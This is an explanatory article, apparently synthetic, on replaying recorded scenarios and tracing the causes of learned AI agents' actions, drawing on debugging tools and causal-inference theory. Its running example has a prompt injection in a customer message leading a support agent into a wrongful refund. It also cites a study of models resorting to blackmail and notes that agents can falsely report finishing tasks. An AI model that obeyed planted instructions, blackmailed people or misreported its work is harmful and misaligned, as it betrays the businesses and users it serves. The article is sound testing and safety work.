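# Scenario replay and causal tracing for testing learned AI agents

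## What are scenario replay and causal tracing?

Scenario replay tests an AI agent by rebuilding a situation the agent has already been in and running it again under controlled conditions. Causal tracing uses these reruns to find what caused a particular action. The tester changes one thing in the rebuilt situation, keeps everything before it the same, and checks whether the agent still acts as it did the first time. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software by recording a run and replaying it. This is more complicated for agents that learned their behaviour, because nobody wrote the rule behind a given action, so there is no line of code to inspect, and because the same agent may act differently in the same situation.

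### A refund that should not have happened

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the agent's rules and refund in full, which security researchers call a prompt injection. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. It should not have issued the refund, and a developer who has the log wants to know what to fix.

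The refund call moved the money, but it only carried out a decision made one step earlier, so Shah calls blaming the call a category error. The decision had its own causes. The planted sentence may have swayed the agent, the lookup may have returned an order that looked eligible, the refund policy in the agent's standing instructions may have been loosely worded, or this agent may refund almost anyone who asks. The log is consistent with all of these explanations because it shows only what happened and in what order.

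Reading the log more carefully is of limited help in finding which step caused a failure. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models asked to name the responsible step on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs. The agent's own stated reasons are also unreliable evidence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where the models resort to blackmail, and regenerated their written reasoning many times from chosen sentences onward. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether blackmail followed. So a support agent that writes "this customer is entitled to a refund" just before paying may have paid for some other reason.

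### Agent, trajectory, scenario and context

An agent is a system with learned behaviour that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a language model with tools or a trained game player. For language models, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the agent as the model together with its harness, the surrounding program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. A tester who replays an old failure with the same model in an updated harness is therefore testing a different agent.

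A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one run. Shah breaks a run down into states, actions, observations and a final outcome, which follow one another like this:

$$s_1 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to s_2 \to a_2 \to o_2 \to \cdots \to s_n \to a_n \to o_n \to y, \qquad a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state the agent decides from at step $k$: its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages so far. The action is $a_k$, and $o_k$ is the observation that comes back, such as the order record. The agent's policy, $\pi$, assigns a probability to every possible action in a given state, and the $\sim$ sign means that the action is drawn at random from those probabilities. The score $y$, between 0 and 1, records how the run turned out. In the refund case, $y$ could be 1 if an unjustified refund left the shop's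 account and 0 otherwise. It is better to take that score from the database than from the agent's closing message because, as Anthropic points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

A scenario is a starting situation that a tester can recreate, including its task, user and environment. In the refund example, it consists of the customer, the message, the order database, the tools and the agent's instructions. Context, the broadest of these terms, covers everything outside the agent's learned parameters that its action may depend on: the user, the conversation, stored memory, tools, data, time and place.

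Much of the context reaches a language model as text inside $s_k$, but the world also has its own state, which the agent sees only in part. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses one symbol for the state of the world and another for the agent's memory. The distinction matters when the world has to be rebuilt for a rerun. Suppose the database holds a note that the customer already received a refund last week, and the agent never looked. The note had no influence on the decision in the original run, but the agent might look in a rerun, and a database rebuilt without the note would then give it the wrong answer.

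### Three ways of running it again

People use "replay" for at least three different procedures, and they do not answer the same questions.

Playback shows or serves the recorded events again without letting the agent make new decisions. A developer stepping through the refund log is doing playback. The developer can see what information the agent had at each step, but not what would have happened if something had been different, because playback only repeats the recorded events.

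Re-execution carries out the recorded actions again in a fresh copy of the environment, usually to restore a state. The agent still makes no decisions. The order lookup runs again because it is in the log. This lets a tester check whether the rebuilt environment behaves like the original. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated retail back office in which agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock. Its program re-executes every recorded action up to a chosen step and compares every observation with the record, byte for byte, before anyone changes anything.

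Resampling lets the agent decide again from the restored state, so it may act differently. It is the only one of the three procedures that provides evidence about what the agent would do. The part of the trajectory that the tester holds fixed is called the prefix, and what the agent does from there in one rerun is called a continuation. If a tester restores the refund case to the moment before the decision and collects a hundred continuations, the share that end in a refund estimates how likely the refund was from that point.

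In practice, researchers combine these methods. Canale and Soulis re-execute the prefix and then resample. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses playback followed by resampling to study systems of several cooperating agents. The system restarts and receives recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen point, then runs live.

Replays also differ in whether the world around the agent responds to its actions. In an open-loop replay, the world follows the recording whatever the agent does, so the customer still thanks the agent for the refund even if the agent has just refused it. In a closed-loop replay, the world responds, so the refused customer may argue, give up or produce a receipt.

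### Why a single rerun proves little

A language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A difference of a few words early on can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different observation and changes what the agent reads from then on.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. With nothing changed between runs, the share of tasks a set-up solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from its worst run to its best. Trajectories for the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least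 once but only 15.5% every time, so for a large share of the tasks the result changed from one attempt to another.

The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the draw, and at temperature 0 the model should always produce its most probable continuation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that outputs still varied at temperature 0, partly because of how servers compute them. When Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed runs from the beginning at temperature 0, the original failure came back 67.97% of the time. Serving the recorded prefix first raised this to 80.78%, which is still far from repeatable.

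Suppose the refund agent pays out wrongly in 30 of every 100 runs. A developer deletes the planted sentence, reruns once and sees no refund. This doesn't show that the deletion fixed the problem, because there was a 70% chance of seeing no refund even if the deletion had no effect. Five clean reruns in a row would still occur by luck about 17% of the time ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). A tester can instead compare the proportion of bad outcomes with and without the change, over enough continuations to tell the two apart. Some recorded runs are poorly suited even to this comparison. Canale and Soulis kept only 103 of 143 candidate runs, because the others did not reliably succeed or fail again after a restart.

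### Observing and intervening

Collecting many runs does not by itself reveal causes. Take two facts about each run of the refund scenario: whether the agent issued a refund ($R$) and whether it sent a refund confirmation ($C$). Say that 30 runs in 100 contain a refund and that the confirmation goes out in exactly those 30. In the logs the two are perfectly correlated, and anyone who sees a confirmation can be certain of a refund. Now the tester intervenes and forces the confirmation to go out in every run. Refunds still occur in 30 runs out of 100. If the tester forces the refund instead, the confirmation follows every time. The logs alone could not have revealed this asymmetry. (A correlation may also come from something behind both variables, as when late deliveries produce angry messages and refunds alike.)

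A structural causal model is a way of writing such knowledge down. It has one equation for each variable, giving the variable's value in terms of its direct causes, plus outside variables for whatever the model leaves unexplained. For the two facts above it is very short:

$$R = U, \qquad C = R,$$

where $U$ is an outside variable that equals 1 with probability 0.3. Each equation runs from right to left, from cause to effect. An intervention, written with the operator "do", strikes out the equation for one variable and puts a fixed value in its place. Under $do(C=1)$ the second equation becomes $C=1$ and the first stays as it was, so that

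$$P(R=1 \mid C=1) = 1 \quad\text{but}\quad P(R=1 \mid do(C=1)) = 0.3.$$

A whole agent run fits the same form. States, actions and observations are the variables, the policy supplies the equation for each action, and the randomness in sampling is an outside variable. Shah lists the interventions this allows at a given step: forcing a particular action, replacing the observation, editing the history, swapping in another model from there on, or redrawing the decision from the unchanged policy. After any of these, the agent makes all later decisions afresh, and the result is a distribution of outcomes, $P(y \mid do(\cdot))$. If editing out the planted sentence brings refunds down from 30 in 100 to 2, the sentence mattered. If they stay near 30, the cause may instead be the policy wording or the order record. Estimating one step's effect from such counts takes further care, because the redraw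 also affects every later step.

Déletang and colleagues distinguish observational and interventional questions from counterfactual ones, which are more demanding. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular run if one thing had been different. Strictly, answering it requires the same randomness as in the original run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to reproduce it. The system saves the random numbers behind each of the model's choices, so a tester can edit the user's request and rerun the model with the same numbers. The environment's randomness has to be inferred from the record. Shah sets shared random numbers aside as hard to apply once two runs have diverged into different texts. Ordinary resampling uses new random numbers. It measures how much a change shifts the odds of a refund from a given point, which is close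 to, but not the same as, finding what caused that particular refund.

### The cause of one particular event

Philosophers call the cause of a single event an actual cause, as opposed to a general regularity such as "smoking causes cancer". The usual test, also used in law, is the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a case where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the test even though it was plainly the cause.

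His remedy is to ask the but-for question while holding certain other facts at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw counts as a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. The refund case can work the same way. Suppose the shop runs a nightly program that refunds any complaint still open at midnight. If the agent had refused, the customer would still have got the money, so a tester who looks only at the final balance would conclude that the agent's decision made no difference. But if the tester holds fixed the fact that the nightly program paid nothing that day, the refund again depends on the agent's decision.

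Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when either of two things would have been enough to produce the outcome. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, the forest still burns when one is removed, and under his definition the two together are the cause, while each alone is only part of it. Similarly, if an agent read a planted instruction and an incorrect order record, and either would have led it to pay, it would still pay when only one was removed, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the cause.

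This definition is one of several, and it remains contested. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as by far the most influential accounts of causation, and notes that dozens of papers try to improve on them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, so he aims only to show that his is useful.

For testing agents, the choice of variables probably matters more than the choice among definitions of causation. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, hold that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular model. In the rock example, a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's as the cause. The model also needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Likewise, if a log merges the refund decision and the refund call into one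 step, a tester cannot tell which of them caused a failure.

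## What did context-aware computing teach about replaying a situation?

Developers of phone and sensor software had to recreate past situations long before there were language-model agents to test. Context-aware software adapts to circumstances such as the user's location and activity, who is nearby and the state of the device. Examples include a phone that mutes itself in meetings and a navigation app that turns the map as the driver turns.

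Faults in context-aware software are hard to reproduce because the circumstances that caused them have usually passed by the time a developer hears of the problem. *A Testing Framework for Multi-Sensor Mobile Applications* (Frajberg, Fraternali and colleagues, 2019) describes how noisy the sensors are. Weather affects GPS, a nearby electrical source disturbs a compass, and accuracy differs from one phone to the next. The readings also depend on one another. The camera image depends on where the phone is and how someone is holding it, so a tester who combines a position from one recording with an image from another may create a situation that could never occur.

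To get around this, some designers took half-finished prototypes outdoors while a hidden person supplied the behaviour that did not work yet, a method called Wizard of Oz testing. Others simulated the surroundings on a computer. Newman, Ackerman and colleagues object in *Bringing the Field into the Lab* (2010) that models of user behaviour are hard to build and often don't resemble real behaviour closely. Frajberg and colleagues cite a similar finding about ContextMonkey, a tool that combines data from several sources and feeds it to an emulated phone. Its synthetic streams could not fully reproduce the complexity of streams recorded in the field. Both groups therefore chose to record real situations and play them back.

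### Recording a day and playing it back

RePlay, a system by Newman and colleagues, starts with capture probes, which are sensors that a designer leaves somewhere or gives to someone to carry, and collects later. The team built two. One is an Android phone that logs its carrier's GPS position over several days. The other is a stationary Linux device that logs the Bluetooth signatures of nearby phones.

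The designer cuts clips, or stretches of sensor data, from these logs. Several clips on a shared timeline make an episode, such as five people travelling to the same meeting. The clips can come from different days, and the designer controls how they line up. If two friends never passed close to each other in the recordings, the designer can shift one friend's Tuesday recording against the other's Thursday recording until they do.

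RePlay then posts the recorded events to the message service that live sensors use. The application under test handles them like live readings and computes a new response.

Before the events reach the application, the designer can apply transforms to a clip:

- The Identity Transform assigns the clip to a different user.
- The Dwell Transform adds a delay, so that someone stays in a place longer than they really did.
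- The GPS Noise Transform adds a chosen amount of random error to the positions.

The episode stores these settings separately and leaves the clip unchanged, so the same clip can appear in other episodes with other settings. Each transform intervenes on one element of the context. If the application behaves differently after an Identity Transform, the difference comes from the user's identity or preferences, because the movements are the same. But the rest of the episode does not adjust to the change. A person who spends an extra twenty minutes in a café might then run to the meeting, but in the transformed clip they walk at their recorded pace.

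The team's worked example is a scenario called "Where is Mark?". One member of the group was sometimes late for meetings, and the others wanted to know whether he was nearly there, just setting out or somewhere else. The group already had a simple friend-finding app, MFinder, and considered adding an estimated time of arrival for each person. They recorded everyone's movements for several days and built an episode in which the group converges on a meeting while "Mark" arrives 20 minutes late after a diversion. They played the episode through two versions of the app, one with the estimate written beside each person's icon and one with the estimate shown by the icon's colour. They also added noise, lengthened stops and varied the number of people.

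They preferred the colours because written labels became unwieldy with more than five people, and an exact time suggested more precision than the estimate had. They also found that the estimates became very inaccurate when someone paused on the way, a problem they say they would not have noticed without RePlay.

Newman and colleagues used their own tool on their own app, and they say that their account illustrates possible benefits and is not empirical evidence that practising designers would accept the tool. The faulty estimates are probably the stronger result, because anyone with the episode could replay it and see the errors, whereas only the team judged the two displays.

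### Order, timing and speed

RePlay dealt mainly with positions, which change slowly. A phone app may also receive touches, network traffic, sound and camera images within the same second. *RERAN* (Gomez, Neamtiu and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that records the raw stream of events from a phone's input devices and replays it. In one example, a single swipe consists of 54 events within 179 milliseconds. If a replay delivers them with delays, the phone treats the swipe as a series of presses. Android's own tool for sending events was too slow, so RERAN uses a program on the phone that injects them directly. It replayed 86 of the top 100 free Android apps and reproduced bugs in apps including Firefox and Facebook.

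RERAN does not capture GPS or camera data, because apps receive these through system services instead of the raw event stream. It also does not capture random numbers or file access. An app that relies on any of these may behave differently in the replay even if every touch arrives on time.

*Versatile yet Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Android* (Hu, Azim and Neamtiu, 2015) presents VALERA, a tool that closes part of this gap. It records the traffic between the app and the Android system, including network data, GPS, camera, microphone and messages from other apps. It also records the order in which the app handled its events. Hu and colleagues show why the order matters with Barcode Scanner, an app that decodes one camera frame at a time and discards any that arrive while it is busy.

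Suppose four frames arrive and the barcode is readable only in the third. In the original run, the message that frame 1 has failed arrives between frames 2 and 3, so the app is free to process frame 3 and reads the barcode. In a replay of the same frames, that message may arrive slightly later, after frame 3. The app is then still busy when frame 3 arrives, so it discards that frame, tries frame 4 and finds nothing.

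Recording a run in great detail can disturb it. Hu and colleagues tried PinPlay, which records in much finer detail than VALERA, on the Amazon shopping app. The phone became so slow that the operating system shut the app down after 90 seconds. A milder slowdown can turn a click into a long click, so the recording contains a gesture the user did not make. VALERA added only about 1% to running time.

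Hu and colleagues consider a replay faithful if, each time the app enters or leaves a screen, the objects on the screen and the app's saved preferences match those in the original run. A user could not then tell the two runs apart. The contents of memory may still differ, so the check could miss a fault that has not yet affected anything visible. By this standard, they replayed 50 popular apps.

A developer can run different versions of an app through the same recorded situations. Frajberg and colleagues did this with PeakLens, an app that labels the mountains in a phone's camera view. Their recorder saves the other sensors' readings whenever a camera frame arrives, so that each image stays with its position and orientation. Testers recorded 56 sequences in mountain areas around the world. People marked the correct positions of the peaks by hand, and 50 sequences passed a check of those marks.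 The main score was the share of frames with an average error below 3 degrees and few false or missing peaks.

A baseline version that used only the orientation sensors scored 21.9% on average. A release that also analysed the camera image scored 55.7%, and the next release scored 58.4%. Although the average changed little between those two releases, one recorded sequence fell from 77% to 32% and another rose from 0% to 98%. Frajberg and colleagues note that replays on a phone are not deterministic, so a drop in one sequence is a reason to replay it several times before attributing the drop to the new release. An average over fresh outdoor trials would have hidden both changes, because no two trials would have shared a situation.

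Their replay ran more slowly than normal use. A Google Pixel ran the app at 30 camera frames per second in normal use but only 27 in replay, and an LG G5 dropped from 24 to 17, because reading stored images is slower than reading the camera. An emulated phone reached 6 at most. Graphics acceleration brought the emulator close to the normal rate but gave the emulated phone unrealistic computing power, and the team did not pursue the emulator.

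### From a context change to a cause

The tools described so far reproduce recorded situations. *MobiCoMonkey* (Ami, Hasan and colleagues, 2018) instead creates difficult situations to look for faults. It runs an app on an emulated phone and changes the context during the run. It can slow the network, switch to an older network type, turn on airplane mode, rotate the screen or press keys. A developer can write the list of changes or have the tool generate one from a seed number, and the same seed always produces the same list. The tool merges its own log with the phone's error log and shows each warning or crash beside the context changes that happened around the same time.

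This narrows the search, but closeness in time is weak evidence of a cause. In a sample log from the paper, the network drops to an older type at 00:36:43 and the screen rotates 22 seconds later. Suppose the app had crashed a second after the rotation. The slow network could still have caused the crash by leaving a download unfinished when the screen redrew. Ami and colleagues leave this judgement to the developer and say that analysing causation and correlation is future work. The developer could also run the same list several times without the rotation, and then several times without the network change.

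Researchers also looked for ways to let people ask a program why it behaved as it did. Ko and Myers built the Whyline, a debugger in which a programmer picks a question about why something did or did not happen and gets an answer drawn from the recorded run. Lim and Dey studied why and why-not questions for context-aware applications. Vermeulen and colleagues built PervasiveCrystal, which lets people ask these questions about a room full of sensors and automatic devices.

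For software that follows explicit rules, the answers can come from the rules themselves. Suppose a phone has a single rule for muting:

$$\text{mute} = \text{meeting} \wedge (n \ge 2).$$

Here "meeting" is true when the calendar shows a meeting, $n$ is the number of colleagues' phones that Bluetooth detects, and $\wedge$ means "and". Suppose the phone rings during a meeting and its owner asks why it did not mute. A program can look up the rule, insert the recorded values (meeting true, $n=1$) and report that the rule was not satisfied because Bluetooth detected only one colleague's phone. It can also work out, without rerunning anything, that one more detected phone would have been enough. If the phone had muted and the owner asked why, the program would list the values that satisfied the rule.

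Such an answer traces the cause back only to the sensor reading. It doesn't explain why Bluetooth didn't detect the second colleague, whose phone may have been switched off. It can also mislead when two rules would each have muted the phone and the program names only one of them.

A large learned model usually has no such rule to look up, though people can read a small decision tree as a set of rules. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs* (2025), point out that a learned model consists of code, parameters and data and often works as a black box. A fault may come from the training data, from the program that did the learning, or from a mismatch between the two. If a neural network decided when to mute the phone, its developer could read every parameter and still not find a condition that failed. A language model can give reasons for its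 decision, but such accounts are unreliable. The tester therefore has to look for the cause by experiment, for instance by restoring the meeting with a second phone present and checking how often the model now mutes.

### Testing a program that keeps learning

Some programs continue to learn while people use them, so their behaviour depends on what has happened since they were installed. Demougeot and colleagues tested one such program, the opportunistic composition engine (OCE), which builds small applications from whatever devices and software components are near the user. In each cycle, OCE detects the available components, proposes a way of connecting them, and learns from whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. It learns by reinforcement, using the user's reactions as rewards.

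Demougeot and colleagues separate the learning program from the model that it produces. A tester of the model asks whether its decisions are good. A tester of the learning program asks whether it produces good models from the experience it gets, which they write as

$$\forall D \in \text{Scope}:\quad P_1(D) \Rightarrow P_2(M_D).$$

$D$ is a sequence of training experience, "Scope" is the set of all such sequences the program might receive, and $M_D$ is the model the program builds from $D$. The formula means that whenever $D$ has property $P_1$, $M_D$ should have property $P_2$. For example, if none of the routes shown to a robot uses a certain corridor, the robot should not use it either. A single $D$ that has $P_1$ but produces a model without $P_2$ is enough to reveal a fault.

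A test scenario in this work is therefore a scripted history, not only a starting situation. In a learning cycle, the script specifies the components present and the ideal connection, which OCE receives as if it were the user's feedback. In a checking cycle, the script specifies the components present and a property that OCE's proposal should have. The two kinds of cycle can alternate. A domain expert writes the script with one tool, and a second tool runs it, replacing both the surroundings and the user.

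In each of the three published tests, the tool ran the scenario 100 times. It compared each proposal with the expected one using the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means they are identical. OCE had a 10% probability of exploring, so it sometimes tried a connection other than the one it had learned to prefer.

In the simplest test, Mary prefers to book meeting rooms by voice. In the first cycle she can use voice, text or touch, and the script rewards voice. In the next cycle the voice component is missing, and the script rewards text. Then voice returns, and OCE should propose it again. It did so in about 90 of the 100 runs, and exploration accounted for the rest.

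Another test examined whether OCE could learn that two components belong together. The user likes to combine the ordinary keyboard with the room's loudspeaker, but prefers the phone's virtual keyboard and speaker when the virtual keyboard is available. The script rewarded each pair in two of the four learning cycles. In the checking cycle the virtual keyboard was unavailable, so OCE should have returned to the room's loudspeaker. In about 90 runs it proposed the phone's speaker instead and scored 0.33. In the other 10 or so it made the right proposal, but only because it was exploring.

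Results split about 90 to 10 in both tests, although the program had learned what it was supposed to in only one of them. A tester who did not know about the exploration setting might have mistaken the 10 wrong proposals in Mary's case for a fault.

The last test was closer to ordinary life. A user moved through a bedroom, a kitchen and a living room. The next day, OCE had to propose the same favourites even though a pressure cooker had appeared, a tablet had become available and a loudspeaker had broken. It made the right proposals in about 90% of runs for each room.

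The keyboard result shows that OCE learned something wrong, but not what. Demougeot and colleagues suggest that OCE may fail to generalise in such cases, but their paper does not try to locate defects. Their tools could probably help a tester do so by deleting or reordering one learning cycle, running the new history another 100 times, and checking whether the wrong speaker still appears. The wider campaign did uncover defects, including one in how OCE handled user feedback, and the developers corrected them. But experts have to write every scenario by hand, with no guarantee that they cover the situations that matter. Nobody has yet tried the method on a program other than OCE. The scripted user is also more consistent than a real person, who may accept a poor proposal out of impatience.

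### What carries over to learned agents

Recording at the boundary of the program carries over well to language-model agents. VALERA recorded only what passed between an app and the phone. For a language-model agent, most of this traffic is text (messages, tool calls and tool results), which is easier to store than a camera stream. The order of events still matters when an agent calls several tools at once or shares files with other agents. Random numbers matter much more for a language model than they did for RERAN, which could ignore them and still replay most popular apps.

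Playing back a fixed recording of the world transfers less well to testing learned agents. The mountains in a PeakLens recording stay where they are, whatever labels the app draws. Replaying the "Where is Mark?" episode is more doubtful, because a colleague who saw that Mark was late might have phoned him, and he might then have taken a taxi. With an agent that acts, the recording can fail at the first new decision. For example, the log contains an order record only because the agent looked it up. If the agent looks up a different order in the rerun, the log contains no reply. The tester then needs a closed-loop replay, which introduces its own errors.

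Changing one element of the context is still a sound method, though the elements are harder to separate. MobiCoMonkey selects from a short list of network types and screen rotations, but no such list exists for the parts of a customer's message. Deleting one sentence from the message may also change its tone and length, so a tester must choose the comparison carefully to find out which part of the context made an agent act.

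The work on OCE applies most directly to agents that keep a memory between conversations. Such an agent's behavior may depend on a preference it stored weeks ago or a correction a user gave it. A tester who restores the conversation and the database but starts the agent with an empty memory leaves out part of the situation, and may conclude that the failure cannot be reproduced.

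## What must be recorded and restored for a faithful replay?

To replay a phone app, developers had to save sensor readings, touches and the timing of both. A language-model agent depends on more than that, much of it outside the agent's own program. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a proposal for verifying what agents did, sorts these dependencies by how a replay can handle them. A calculation that always gives the same output for the same input needs no recording, because a tester can run it again. A database changes over time, but a tester can replay against a saved copy. A replay cannot reproduce something that varies if nobody captured it.

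For the refund agent, the main inputs are these:

| Input | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model responses | Each response, with the full request that produced it | The model gives a different answer |
| Tool results | Each result, with the tool's name and arguments | The delivery service now lists the parcel as delivered |
| Files and databases | A copy from the chosen step, or the recorded actions that rebuild it | The order already shows a refund |
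| Clock | Every reading the program took | The order is now too old for a refund |
| Random-number state | The seed and the position reached in the sequence | A lookup that failed by chance now succeeds |
| Credentials | Which logins were valid and which tokens were identical, with the secrets removed | A login that used to work now fails |
| Agent memory | The stored notes as they stood before the run | The agent does not know that this customer complained before |
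| Model version | The exact model and the settings sent to it | The tester examines a different model |
| Order of events | A number for each event | The agent reads the order before an update instead of after it |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) adds the prompt, the tool definitions, the program that parses the model's output and the rule that ends a run. It also recommends saving both the sampling settings the tester requested and those that reached the provider.

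### Answering the agent from a recording

Much of this information crosses a network, so a tester can capture it there without changing the agent's code. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that does this by placing a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the services it calls. The proxy saves every request and response, including those to and from the language model. In a replay, agrepl starts the agent's program again with no access to the outside network. For each request the program sends, agrepl finds the matching request in the recording and returns the saved response.

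To find the match, the tool reduces each request to a key. agentape, another open-source recorder, uses a key for web requests that looks like this:

$$K = (\text{method},\ \text{address},\ h(\text{body})).$$

The method indicates whether the request reads or writes, and $h$ is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The key leaves out the request's headers because they contain login details that vary between machines.

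A key can be too strict to match requests that differ only trivially. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that hashes the entire model request, including instructions, messages and tool definitions. If the refund agent's instructions began with the current time, every replayed request would differ from the recording unless the tester also restored the clock. Tool-call IDs cause a similar problem, so Docker's agent program cagent converts them to a standard form before matching (Docker, *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*).

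A key can also be too loose. If the agent checks a customer's balance before and after a refund, the two requests are identical but the correct responses differ, so the tool needs to know which check comes first. agentrr's *Deterministic record-and-replay debugger for AI agent runs* describes a small package that expects events in their recorded order and treats any mismatch as a divergence. Luan and colleagues likewise check the position and content of each request.

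But strict order causes false alarms. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, after a prompt change, looks up an insurance policy before the related submission instead of after it. The order of these lookups makes no difference, but a replay that serves responses in a fixed order returns the wrong document. The paper recommends stand-in tools that match each call by its arguments and by the simulated state of the session. Such a tool can return the right balance before and after the refund and also handle the reordered lookups.

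Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays of five workloads, with the median step taking 98.3% less time than in the original. This is good evidence that agrepl returns recorded answers correctly, but not evidence of what the agent would decide if asked again, because the model never runs during replay. The agrepl project page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution." If a refund agent pays out wrongly in 30 of every 100 runs, all 250 replays of one bad run would show the wrong payout. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents another recording system, likewise claims determinism only for the mode that substitutes stored model responses.

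A proxy also misses whatever stays inside the agent's machine, such as a clock reading, a local file or a random number. If any of these differs during replay, it can change a later request, and the recording may contain no response to the changed request.

### Testing a repair against an old failure

A developer who has repaired a tool can't test it by replaying only recorded answers, because the new code has to run. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a system that answers some calls from the record and runs the others live. The developer marks boundaries in the agent's program where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time the program crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input and output, along with details such as the model version. The developer then chooses which crossings to run live in the replay, a method Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

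One of their test cases involves a trading agent. A customer asked for a trade worth about $1,000, but the tool read the dollar amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The replay returns the model's original response, which contains the faulty order, and then runs the repaired tool on it. The test passes if the tool blocks the order. If the replay also returned the tool's recorded result, the test would report the bad sale even after the code was repaired.

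Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, and 30 harmless rewordings did not make them fail. Because the same people wrote the incidents, repairs and tests, the result mainly shows that the mechanism works.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing a comparison sign, to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Another 110 did not affect what the tool did with the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The remaining 31 affected details the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes allowed the original unsafe action. Tests that returned every recorded result detected none of the 192 changes.

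Testing with a single recording can miss errors, as the 110 undetectable alterations show. For example, a refund cap with the wrong threshold may still block the recorded amount, so a developer would need recordings with other amounts to detect the error.

Chronicle stops a replay with an error if the program calls a tool more or fewer times than in the original run, but it does not detect calls that only change order. It also gives no warning when a clock reading or database query runs live because the developer forgot to mark it. All six incidents used simulated models with fixed outputs instead of real ones, so the 20 identical repetitions that Chawla and Koul report provide little evidence about an agent with a real model.

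### Why a model varies at temperature 0

The tester has to call the model again to learn what the agent would decide now. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the answer can change even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

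$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the huge sum. A language model adds up many numbers to score each possible next token (piece of text). The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

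The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

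LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, list two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that also reduce variation inside the server. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

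Testers who run a model on their own servers can use these fixes, but users of a hosted model cannot control how the provider groups requests. In a small comparison, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*) re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of four comparable answers matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test used temperature 1.0, and the provider may have ignored the seed, so rounding may not have caused the mismatches.

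For resampling, the agent must be as likely to produce each continuation from the restored situation as it was from the original. The answers need not be identical, because resampling relies on continuations that can differ.

### Identical snapshots with different futures

A snapshot saves the environment's state at one moment, so a tester can return to it without repeating the earlier steps. Testers usually check a snapshot by restoring several copies and comparing their hashes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether copies that pass this check also behave like the run they came from.

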